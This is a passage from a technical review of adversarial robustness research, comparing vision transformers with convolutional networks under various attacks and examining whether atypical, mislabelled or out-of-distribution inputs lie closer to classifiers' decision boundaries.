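The single-step attack gave very different results at the same budget. A large pre-trained ResNet kept 61% accuracy, while the transformers kept 23% to 30% and an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 12%. Since stronger attacks broke all of them completely, this ranking reflects how well one gradient step works on each model and is little evidence about boundary distances.

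The models also differed in pre-training. Transformers usually learn from a large image collection before training on ImageNet, but many of the convolutional networks in these studies did not. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, gave both kinds of network the same pre-training, on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. They attacked the networks using eight-step PGD with a budget of one brightness step. In both families, robustness improved with more data and with larger models, up to about 300 million parameters. The transformers did better than ResNets of equal size when both were pre-trained on the smallest dataset, and still did better under PGD with the middle one.

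Shao and colleagues found no such benefit from pre-training. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept 8% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the similar network without pre-training. Part of the disagreement may come from the perturbation budget, since Shao and colleagues used one a quarter as large as that of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) found that the extra data helped a transformer against larger perturbations but not against the smallest ones.

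### Distances from minimum-norm attacks

Few of these studies measured the smallest perturbation directly. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) came closest, by comparing the perturbations that the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack needed on each model. The attack succeeded about equally often on all the models except the largest transformer, where it succeeded less often. It needed larger perturbations on the plain transformers than on the ResNets. Among the hybrids, T2T-ViT-14 was less robust than a ResNet, but its larger version was more robust.

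These distances are loose upper bounds because the attack ran only 10 iterations for each value of the penalty weight, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used up to 10,000. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly the attack progresses on each model. The label-only distances of Zhou and colleagues weakly support the same ranking.

The ranking does not hold for every norm. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested 100 images with JSMA, an attack that changes the pixels with the most influence on the output. It succeeded on every model, changing less than 1% of the pixels on the plain transformers and more on the convolutional networks. The convolutional networks were therefore farther from the boundary under ℓ0. Aldahdooh and colleagues still described the plain transformers as more robust, partly because each pixel had to change by more than 0.8. Their fixed-budget results also varied by norm, with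 hybrids doing best against PGD under ℓ2 and the small plain transformer doing best under ℓ∞.

The main tests used 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly, which avoids counting mistakes as distances of zero. This probably also removes many atypical examples, since a single failure by any model excluded an image. The results therefore describe the easier part of ImageNet, and differences between architectures there may not extend to outliers.

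### Attacks on whole patches

By 2022, several teams had concluded that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, suspected this was because researchers had designed the attacks for convolutional networks. Their attack changes only one to four patches of the image, but by any amount. Each patch is 1/196 of the image, or about 0.5%.

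For a transformer, the attack adds up the attention each patch receives from all the others in the fifth layer and picks the patch with the highest total. It then changes the pixels in that patch over 250 iterations to increase both the classification loss and the attention the patch receives. Where the gradients of the two goals conflict, it removes the conflicting part. On a convolutional network, which has no attention weights, the attack picks the patch with the largest average gradient.

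Fu and colleagues also ran versions of the attack that limit how much each pixel in the patch may change. The table compares DeiT-S, a small transformer, with ResNet-50 when the attack changes one patch.

| Largest change per pixel | DeiT-S: accuracy | ResNet-50: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer withstands small changes to the patch better than the convolutional network does, but large changes worse. The number of pixels changed has a similar effect. When the attack could change only 0.05% of the image's pixels (about 25), all in one patch, DeiT-S kept 69% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 57%. With 0.5% of the pixels, which is nearly the whole patch, DeiT-S kept 8% and ResNet-50 kept 24%. When the attack could change 0.5% of the pixels anywhere in the image, ResNet-50 was again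 less accurate, at 0.2% against 3.6% for DeiT-S.

The attack depends little on its attention-based parts, even though self-attention is an obvious explanation for the transformers' disadvantage because it lets a single corrupted patch affect all the others at once. Picking the patch at random still reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.4%. For the larger DeiT-B, adding the attention term to the loss lowered accuracy from 22% to 19%, compared with 23% for ResNet-152, the corresponding convolutional network. The transformers' disadvantage is therefore large for DeiT-S but slight for DeiT-B.

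The search also failed in some cases. When the attack could change 0.05% of the pixels, ResNet-50 kept 49% accuracy if the attack could use any patches and 39% if it was limited to 32. Every perturbation allowed in the second case is also allowed in the first, so the less restricted attack failed to find an existing adversarial perturbation for at least 10% of the images.

An attack that pastes in textures gave the opposite ranking. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) used four patches covering up to 10% of the image, which reduced accuracy to 48% for DeiT-S and 20% for ResNet-50. They attributed the gap to training, because DeiT's standard recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and so exposes the model to foreign patches. ResNet-50 reached 49% when trained with CutMix, and 52% with a second augmentation method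 added. However, CutMix can't explain the results of Fu and colleagues, because it should have helped the transformers there too.

### Attacks on frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Kim and colleagues wrote an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner that can change the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases. In each case, the attack balances the ℓ2 size of the resulting change in the image against the classification loss.

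They ran the attack with eight different trade-off weights and plotted the success rate against image quality in decibels. This quality measure is the ℓ2 norm on another scale. For a 224 × 224 colour image, 40 decibels corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9, and 50 decibels to about 1.2.

Changing the pixels worked best on the ResNets, while changing the phases worked best on the ViT and Swin transformers. At larger perturbation sizes, where most attacks succeeded, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets against pixel changes but less robust against changes to magnitude or phase. At smaller sizes, above 45 to 50 decibels, the ResNets were more vulnerable than all the transformers to pixel changes, and some transformers were about as robust as the ResNets against changes to magnitude or phase. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its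 having been trained to imitate a convolutional network. Without that step, it was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

This is evidence about the attacks as well as about any special weakness of transformers. Changing the phases changes the pixels, so the pixel attack could in principle have made the same change. If the phase attack succeeds at a smaller ℓ2 distance, the pixel attack failed to find that perturbation. An ordinary pixel attack can therefore overestimate the distance to the boundary by more on transformers than on ResNets. Shirian and colleagues also found that restricting some ℓ1 attacks improved them on ViT-B/16, which supports the same conclusion.

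Kim and colleagues found that a phase attack on ResNet-50 worked better when they restricted it to the highest frequencies than when it could use all frequencies, so the unrestricted search again missed a stronger attack.

Their explanation is that convolutional networks rely more on fine detail and transformers more on broad structure. Shao and colleagues had reached a similar view by filtering finished PGD perturbations. When they kept only the high frequencies and raised the budget from 0.001 to 0.01, accuracy fell from 48% to 3% for a ResNet and from 66% to 33% for ViT-B/16. When they kept only the low frequencies, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for both models. Because they filtered the perturbations after the attack, these results show which part of each perturbation lowered accuracy, but an attack restricted to the same frequencies from the start might have found stronger perturbations.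 Aldahdooh and colleagues described the opposite pattern for ResNet-50, with perturbations concentrated in the low frequencies, but they based this on heat maps of example images.

### What remains when training is matched

Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers and had trained the two differently. They trained a transformer, DeiT-S (22 million parameters), and a convolutional network, ResNet-50 (25 million), for 100 passes each through the training data. The transformer reached 76.8% accuracy and the ResNet 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, the transformer's accuracy fell to 22% and the ResNet's to 18%.

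That four-point gap is much smaller than those Shao and colleagues found. Their version of DeiT-S, which learned partly from a convolutional network, kept 43% under the same attack and budget. The images were different, but the change in training seems to have mattered far more here than the choice between attention and convolution.

The match was only partial, since each model kept its own optimiser and the transformer also had stronger data augmentation. Identical recipes can also make a comparison unfair. Bai and colleagues first tried adversarial training with each model's usual settings. DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% accuracy under a light PGD attack, because perturbed images with strong augmentation were too hard to learn from. When they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, it reached 44%. Training it with the ResNet's recipe instead prevented the collapse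 but lowered its accuracy by eight points under a stronger PGD attack.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 initially had 26.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 35.5% for DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues then replaced its ReLUs with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which makes adversarial training less effective. With GELU the ResNet also reached 35.5%, so the activation function accounted for the whole difference, rather than attention or convolution.

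Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared ViT-S with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of similar size. They trained both against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at that budget and at budgets of 2 under ℓ2 and 75 under ℓ1. The improved training in the table started from a normally trained model, added strong augmentation and ran for 300 epochs. The convolutional stem uses a few small convolutions in place of the first step, which cuts the image into separate patches.

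| Model and training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, basic | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, improved | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, improved, with stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, basic | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, improved | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, improved, with stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

With the improved training and the stem, the convolutional network leads by 1.4 points under ℓ∞, and the transformer leads by about 2 points under the other two norms. The stem alone raised both models' accuracy under ℓ2 by at least ten points. But Shao and colleagues had found that, with ordinary training, placing convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 40% to 28%. They suspected that such layers learn fine patterns that are useful but easy to disturb. Adversarial training might discourage the layers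 from learning these patterns, though the two front ends also differed greatly in size.

Newer results do not consistently favor one architecture. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own adversarially trained models, reports that ViT-S/16 beats ResNet-50 by 4.3 points under AutoAttack at 4/255. That is less than half the gain Bai and colleagues got by changing the ResNet's activation function.

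*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks with up to 90 million parameters, each adapted by adversarial training to six small datasets, with separately tuned settings. After 50 epochs of training, a convolutional network did best on every dataset. The best configuration overall was a ConvNeXt, which averaged 66% accuracy across unperturbed images, common distortions such as blur, and AutoAttack under three norms.

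The loss function affected that ranking. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained from TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between the model's outputs on perturbed and unperturbed images, while transformers did about as well with ordinary adversarial training. Tuning had a fixed compute budget, so slower networks may have had fewer trials. The study leaves open whether transformers would catch up at larger sizes.

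*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) includes some larger models. At 4/255, AutoAttack left Swin-L with 62.3% accuracy, ConvNeXt-L with 60.1%, ViT-B/16 with 49.7% and ResNet-101 with 42.2%. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are the fairest comparison because both come from the RobustBench leaderboard, have just under 200 million parameters and were trained for 300 epochs. Swin-L's lead of 2.2 points on 1,000 images is too small to show much about attention. ViT-B/16 is less than half their size, and ResNet-101 is smaller still and had a shorter training schedule.

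These figures also give a rough idea of distances, because a model that classifies more than half of the images correctly at a given budget has a median adversarial distance larger than that budget. Under AutoAttack, the median is above 4/255, or 0.0157, for the adversarially trained Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and slightly below 0.001 for the ordinary ViT-S/16 of Shao and colleagues. The models also differ in size and other details, but this factor of more than 15 is far larger than any difference between transformers and convolutional networks under similar training.

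A decision boundary can be far from an image and still differ from where people would draw it. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their four robust models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one model in each pair agrees with any given answer, but no model did clearly better than the others. The results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because those models played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

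### Text, tables and particle collisions

Pixel norms require every coordinate to be a number on the same scale and any small change to give another valid input, and text meets neither condition. A text transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, and a slightly altered vector usually corresponds to no word. Attacks on text models therefore replace words or characters, as Shao and colleagues note.

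In text, the smallest perturbation is usually the one with the fewest replacements. For characters, one can count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For words, attackers normally allow only synonyms, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label as well as the model's prediction. Adding words to the list of allowed replacements can shorten the smallest distance but never lengthen it.

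Short distances can be found exactly when distance is the number of words replaced, an advantage over the continuous case. In a sentence of 20 words with ten synonyms each, there are 200 ways to replace one word and 19,000 ways to replace two. A program can try them all, and if none changes the class, the distance is at least three. Five replacements allow about 1.6 billion combinations, so finding longer distances depends, as in the continuous case, on a search that may miss the minimum.

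Replacement counts are a rather crude way to compare outliers with ordinary texts. Many texts will tie at one or two replacements, and two replacements change a third of a six-word sentence but less than 1% of a 300-word page. Rare words may also have fewer synonyms on the list, in which case a text full of them would look robust only because the attacker has fewer options.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues cite earlier work on text in which attention-based models tended to withstand attacks better than recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Mahmood and colleagues mention a conjecture that the large amounts of text used in pre-training contribute to this advantage. The amount of pre-training data is therefore a confounder here, as it is in the image studies.

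Tables mix quantities that have no common unit, such as age, income and occupation. Measuring the size of a perturbation therefore requires deciding how many years of age count as much as a thousand dollars of income, and how large a change it is to replace "nurse" with "teacher". Some entries, such as a date of birth, may have to stay fixed, and others have to stay consistent with each other.

The choice of scale can determine whether outliers look vulnerable. Suppose a loan model changes its answer for two applicants when their stated income falls by 10%. One earns $40,000 and the other $2 million, and the standard deviation of income in the data is $40,000. The first applicant is then 0.1 standard deviations from the boundary and the second is 5 standard deviations away. As a proportion of income, the two distances are equal. If distance is measured by the change in an applicant's income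 rank, the second is probably closer, because few applicants have incomes between $1.8 million and $2 million.

Distances are similarly hard to compare across models of particle-collision data. A collision produces a varying number of particles, each with an energy and a direction, and the order in which the detector lists them has no meaning. Simple networks take a fixed list of numbers, graph networks treat the particles as linked points, and transformers relate each particle to every other. A fair comparison needs a distance that stays the same when the particles are reordered. The detector's measurement error is a natural unit for this distance, since a smaller change could have occurred without an attacker.

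## Ranking examples by typicality and by adversarial distance

Comparing models shows how far the decision boundary typically is from the data, but testing the claim about outliers requires comparing inputs on the same model. One way is to rank the examples in a dataset by typicality and by adversarial distance, then check whether the two rankings agree. The outliers in this comparison all come from the dataset, so they are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled examples, not out-of-distribution inputs.

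### Counting attack steps

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, used an attack to choose images that would show people what a network had learned. They counted how many gradient steps it took to change a ResNet-101's prediction for an ImageNet photograph. They called an image a prototype of its class if the network still classified it correctly after ten steps, and a criticism, meaning a poor fit to the class, if one step changed the prediction. In another part of the study, ten steps reduced the network's accuracy from 77% to 8%. At that step size, about a tenth of the correctly classified images would count as prototypes.

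Stock and Cisse then tested whether these images helped people classify new ones. Each person saw six classes, with six images per class, and assigned a new image to one of the classes. People were right 55% of the time when the six images were prototypes, 57% when three of them were criticisms, and 50% when the images were chosen at random. The 1,600 answers were spread over seven conditions, so each percentage has a standard error of more than three points, and the gap between 57% and 50% could be due to chance.

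In the class "basketball", white people appear in about 55% of the training images and Black people in 53%. Among the prototypes that Stock and Cisse inspected, the shares were 44% and 78%, and among the criticisms they were 90% and about 20%. Images of white players were thus common in the training data but easy to push out of the class. The number of steps needed to push an image out depends on what the network has learned about the class, which can differ from what is typical in the data.

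Some photographs are also easy to perturb because they show more than one thing. When Stock and Cisse showed people perturbed images with the network's new labels, people accepted 22% of the labels as relevant. In one case, the label changed from "jeep" to "ambulance", and the vehicle had a red cross on it.

### Five scores for every image

Carlini and colleagues built on this idea but replaced the number of steps with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack finds. This measures distance more accurately and takes 10 to 100 times as long. They used the predicted-class version of the problem. They compared adversarial distance with four other scores:

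- Retraining stability: train a model on data that includes the example, continue the training on data that doesn't, and measure how much the model's output for the example changes.
- Ensemble agreement: train many models of different sizes on different parts of the data, and average the difference between the outputs of each pair.
- Confidence: take the probability that each model in such an ensemble gives to its top class, and average it over the models.
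- Private training: train a series of models with differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how much any one example can affect the result. The score is the strictest privacy setting at which the models still reliably classify the example correctly.

These scores can differ for the same image. If every model gives an image a 50% chance of being a sneaker and a 50% chance of being an ankle boot, ensemble agreement is perfect but confidence is low.

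Carlini and colleagues computed the five scores for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found them all highly correlated. The strongest correlation was between agreement and confidence. Adversarial distance correlated very strongly with retraining stability on the three smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it correlated most strongly with agreement and confidence. They explain that models give most MNIST images, even mislabelled ones, a probability of 0.999 or more, so confidence hardly separates them. ImageNet is much harder, and a model's confidence there is a better indicator of how close an image is to the boundary.

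### The human study

To compare the scores with human judgement, Carlini and colleagues recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw grids of nine random images from one class of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and picked either the best or the worst example in each grid. They assessed more than 100,000 images in total. The form had 30 grids, so they probably made about 12,000 choices.

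People agreed much more about bad examples than about good ones. When 50 people saw identical grids, agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% for random choices.

People's choices were correlated with all five scores. On MNIST, for example, the relationship with adversarial distance was clear but much weaker than it could have been. 25% of the choices for the worst image fell in the tenth of the dataset with the smallest distances. The figure would be 10% if choices were unrelated to distance, and 61% if people had always picked the image with the smallest distance in the grid, since 61% of grids of nine random images include at least one from that tenth.

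The instructions also affect what this result means. Participants had to pick an image that did not belong to the class, if there was one, and otherwise the image that was hardest to recognise. The "worst" images are therefore more often mislabelled or ambiguous than merely rare. A biplane may be an unusual aeroplane, but few people would find it hard to recognise. The study supports the claim about outliers for images that people find mislabelled or hard to recognise, but provides less evidence about atypical examples with an obvious label.

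### Differences between classes

The MNIST "1"s are the clearest exception to the general pattern. Models classify them with extremely high confidence, yet their adversarial distances are small. They are not outliers in any ordinary sense, since "1" is the most common digit in the MNIST training set. Their distances are probably small partly because a "1" is a single thin stroke, so a little extra brightness in the right place makes it resemble a 7 or a 4. Ranking by retraining stability gives a similar result, with almost no "1"s in the top 30% of the training set.

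Other datasets have similar differences between classes. Fashion-MNIST contains equal numbers of shirts and trousers, but in the tenth of the training images with the lowest retraining stability, shirts outnumber trousers fourteen to one. Shirts look like T-shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses, whereas no other class looks much like trousers. In the lowest tenth of CIFAR-10, cats outnumber cars six to one.

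Ranking a whole dataset by adversarial distance partly ranks its classes by how much they resemble other classes. Suppose the "outliers" in a study are mostly shirts and the "typical" images are mostly trousers. The outliers will be closer to the boundary even if odd shirts and ordinary shirts are equally far from it. Comparing examples only with others of the same class avoids this problem.

### Memorised exceptions and rare forms

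Carlini and colleagues defined a "memorised exception" as an image in the top quarter for the ensemble scores and in the bottom half for both the boundary scores and private training. About 10% of the 5,000 images with the smallest adversarial distances in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet this definition.

The ImageNet classes with memorised exceptions include several pairs that mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "missile" and "projectile", and "laptop" and "notebook". As with the sneakers that look like ankle boots, the exceptions in these pairs are close to the boundary because of how the dataset defines its classes, and they may be typical laptops or sunglasses.

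Carlini and colleagues also looked for "uncommon submodes", images that did poorly under private training but well on the other scores. In MNIST, these included every "1" in the training set that has serifs. These digits are rare but have an obvious label, and the result shows that such atypical inputs can be easy to classify. It doesn't show that serif "1"s are far from the boundary, because by the paper's description an image could qualify through its ensemble scores alone.

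### Which comparisons are circular

Comparing the two rankings is circular if small adversarial distances define the outliers, and this can happen in less obvious ways. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes a study that gradually increased the perturbation size and took the classes the model misclassified first as likely to have low density. A density score computed this way measures vulnerability, so it can't be evidence for the view, which the survey attributes to several other works, that inputs in low-density regions are easier to attack.

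Two of the four scores that Carlini and colleagues compared with adversarial distance, retraining stability and confidence, are also closely related to the decision boundary. They point out that retraining stability measures the distance to the boundary by moving the boundary instead of the input. Suppose retraining raises the gap between the two highest logits by 0.5. With two classes, the model's confidence rises from 73% to 82% for an image whose gap was 1, but by only about 0.002 percentage points for an image whose gap was 10. The stability score is therefore lowest for images with small gaps. Confidence depends on the same gap, which is also the numerator in the formula for the distance to a linear boundary. Both scores would therefore correlate with adversarial distance even if typicality had no effect on it.

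Ensemble agreement is somewhat more independent, because it compares many models trained on different data, but models also tend to disagree near a boundary. Private training and human choices provide the best tests. The noise in private training hides patterns that only a few examples share, so the score reflects how much support an example has from the rest of the data. People's choices don't depend on any model. Both measures correlate with adversarial distance in the expected direction.

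A further independent score is the memorisation score. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, give its definition for an example x with label y:

P(correct when x is in the training data) − P(correct when x is left out),

where "correct" means that the model predicts y, and the probabilities are over repeated training runs. An ordinary 7 might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the other 7s are enough to learn from. An oddly written 7 might score 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. But a 4 with the label 9 could score 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so a high score doesn't distinguish atypical examples from mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues criticise current research for confusing the two, since a model may need to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly, whereas memorising wrong labels makes it less robust.

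Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, compared this score with a measure of how stable a network's classifications are. They added random noise to the network's internal activations, ran the same image through it many times, and recorded the escape noise, the level at which the original class was no longer the output in more than half of the runs. In one example on CIFAR-10, the network still classified a typical horse as a horse in most runs at a noise level of 0.2, but it began to classify an unusual horse as a bird or an aeroplane at much lower levels.

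For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise correlated strongly with the memorisation score, and highly memorised images changed class at much lower noise levels. Escape noise also correlated strongly with the consistency score, which is the share of repeatedly trained models that classify an example correctly. Ren and colleagues saw similar trends when they added the noise to the pixels.

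This comparison is not circular, because neither score uses the boundary of the network under test. However, escape noise depends on how the boundary curves and how many other classes are nearby, as well as on the input's distance from the boundary. If the boundary between two classes is flat, for example, symmetric random noise of any size leaves an input on its own side more than half of the time, so the input never "escapes", however close to the boundary it is. The result makes it more plausible that memorised images have small adversarial distances, but it does not measure them.

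### Whether the same images are vulnerable on every model

If short distances are due to the images themselves, the same images should be vulnerable on different models and to different attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that their rankings stayed broadly the same when they changed the architecture or the training settings. They had discarded two other candidate scores, the size of the loss gradient and how early in training a model learned the example, because those scores lacked this stability.

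Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested the idea more directly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the smallest successful perturbation of each image on four convolutional networks. For a single-step ℓ∞ attack, they called an image attackable if this perturbation was smaller than 0.05 and robust if it was larger than 0.39.

They then trained a small network, the detector, to predict which images were attackable and which were robust. It learned from the internal representations of three of the networks and had no access to the fourth. The table shows how well it identified images that were attackable, or robust, on all four networks. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines the share of flagged images that qualify with the share of qualifying images that the detector flags.

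| Images to identify | Confidence of the three known models | Confidence of the fourth model | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Confidence is almost as good as the detector at finding attackable images but much worse at finding robust ones. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the boundary. The gap on robust images is partly due to the attack. A limit of 0.39 allows every pixel to change by about 100 of the 255 brightness steps, so images that count as robust are probably those on which the single-step attack fails. The detector may have learned to recognise such failures.

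Raina and Gales's results also contain good evidence that the networks share vulnerable images. They scored how well each method found images that were attackable on the fourth network and on none of the other three, and the best F1 score was below 0.02. A method that flagged every image would score 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of images that qualify, so fewer than 1% of the images can have been vulnerable on the fourth network alone.

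The ranking of the images also changed little from one attack to another. Raina and Gales compared the single-step attack with five others, including the Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rankings of defended models, by contrast, can change completely from one norm to another.

The attacks all follow gradients, so they may overestimate the distances of the same images, which could explain some of the agreement. Raina and Gales also did not measure typicality, so their results show that some images are consistently easier to attack, but not that these are the unusual ones.

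### How the choice of images affects an experiment

The differences between images are large enough to affect attack benchmarks. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) examined the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the total, that five convolutional networks and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L) all classified correctly. The study attacked each image on one model and tested for transfer, meaning whether the result also fooled the other models.

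They first applied ordinary distortions to the images: uniform noise, Gaussian noise and changes in contrast. They called an image fragile if at least one distortion changed at least one model's answer, and hard otherwise. This gave 9,615 fragile images and 9,410 hard ones. The table shows how often perturbations from a PGD attack transferred.

| Attacked model → tested model | All images | Fragile images | Hard images |
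|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 28% | 44% | 14% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| ViT-B → ResNet-50 | 11% | 20% | 2% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67% | 81% | 53% |

Fragile images were easier to attack for every pair of models. But "fragile" here means that a moderate distortion changes a model's prediction, which is already a sign that the boundary is near. It does not measure whether the image is unusual. As in the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, using only images that every model classified correctly probably removed many atypical ones.

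Ozbulak and colleagues then looked for a quick way to predict which images were easy to attack. The best predictor of perturbation size was the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest, which is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain. Its correlation with the size of the smallest perturbation that transferred was between −0.54 and −0.66, depending on the attack and the norm, so the ratio accounts for at most 44% of the variation in size. These perturbations are also larger than minimal ones because they had to fool a different model from the one used to compute them.

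Many benchmarks use about 1,000 images, so Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size. Transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples, and average perturbations by up to 1.01 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. The 12.5-point spread is about what chance would produce. If half of the attacks succeed, the success rate in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 samples are typically almost eight standard deviations apart. Two random samples will usually differ by only a point or two. The risk of a skewed result is greater when researchers choose images by a rule that favours one kind. Excluding images with very high or very low probability ratios reduced the spread in transfer rates to 7.6 points.

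ViT-L, with about 300 million parameters, is the largest model in any of these studies. It is small by current standards, so the rankings may not hold for today's largest models.

### Texts

For text, the agreement between attacks mostly disappears. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated their experiment with film reviews labelled positive or negative and tweets labelled by emotion, using four transformers with about 110 million parameters each. They measured the size of a perturbation mainly by how much it changed a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning, rather than by how many words it replaced.

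The detector again worked on a model it had not seen. For finding texts attackable on all four models, its F1 score was 0.28 on reviews and 0.44 on tweets, compared with at most 0.11 and 0.30 for methods based on confidence. It had learned from TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. When Raina and Gales tested it on BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model, it was no better than confidence at finding attackable texts.

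The two attacks rank the texts quite differently. The rank correlation between their perturbation sizes was below 0.17 for every model and dataset, compared with above 0.8 for images. Each attack has its own rules about which words it may replace and with what. The smallest perturbation under one set of rules may not be allowed under the other, so the rankings could differ even if both attacks searched perfectly.

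Raina and Gales tried four attacks on film reviews that a model had classified correctly. Each attack changed the model's answer for between 61% and 85% of the reviews, and at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. With BERT, the best single attack succeeded on 81% of the reviews and all four together on 96%. If the attacks had succeeded independently of one another, the combined figure would have been 99.7%. A few texts therefore seem to resist every attack, but most texts that withstand one attack are vulnerable to another. A study that uses only TextFooler and finds unusual texts easier to attack may not get the same result with BAE.

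## Inputs from outside the training distribution

Outliers can also come from outside the dataset, as when a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles is shown a photograph of a house number. Most of the evidence about where such out-of-distribution inputs lie relative to the decision boundary comes from research on detectors. A detector scores each input and flags those with low scores, so the system can decline to answer. If out-of-distribution inputs lie closer to the boundary than ordinary ones, the distance to the boundary should work as a score.

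### Distances at the last layer

Running an attack on every input would make a detector slow. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured distance in feature space instead, at the layer just before the logits. There the network has reduced the image to a feature vector z, and the logit of class c is w_c·z + b_c. The rest of the network is therefore a linear classifier, so the exact formula for linear classifiers applies. The distance from z to the plane on which class c ties with the predicted class p is

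D(z, c) = |(w_p − w_c)·z + (b_p − b_c)| / ‖w_p − w_c‖.

Beyond this plane, class c scores higher than p, but a third class may score higher than both. Reaching a point classified as c can therefore require moving farther than D(z, c), but never less. The formula is exact for the nearest plane because the shortest path to it crosses no other plane, so p remains the highest-scoring class until that plane is reached. If the planes for three rival classes are at distances 2, 3 and 5, the decision boundary is exactly 2 away, and the nearest point classified as the third rival is at least 5 away.

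Liu and Qin checked the formula by running the Carlini–Wagner attack on the feature vectors. The attack's upper bound and the formula's lower bound differed by less than 1.5%. The attack took almost a second per image and class, while the formula added no measurable time because its numerator is a logit gap that the network computes anyway.

### Dividing by the distance from the mean

The fDBD detector averages D over all the classes the network did not predict, then divides the average by ‖z − μ‖, the distance from z to the mean feature vector μ of the training images.

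Dividing by the distance to μ matters because feature vectors farther from μ also tend to be farther from the boundary. In Liu and Qin's idealised model, every separating plane passes through μ, so doubling z − μ doubles the distance to each plane. Suppose an ordinary image is 10 units from the mean and 4 from the planes on average, and an out-of-distribution image is 20 from the mean and 5 from the planes. The out-of-distribution image is farther from the planes, but its ratio is 0.25 and the ordinary image's is 0.4, which is the expected order.

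The table shows how well each quantity separated ordinary ImageNet images from those of four other sources, using a ResNet-50. Each figure is the share of pairs, one ordinary image and one from the other source, in which the ordinary image scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the planes | 90.5% | 85.6% | 83.1% | 86.8% |
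| Distance from the mean | 47.8% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 41.9% |
| Ratio (fDBD) | 93.7% | 87.0% | 84.3% | 92.1% |

The first row is most relevant to the claim about outliers, because the ratio is no longer the size of any perturbation. Even without the division, ordinary images were farther from the planes in at least 83% of pairs.

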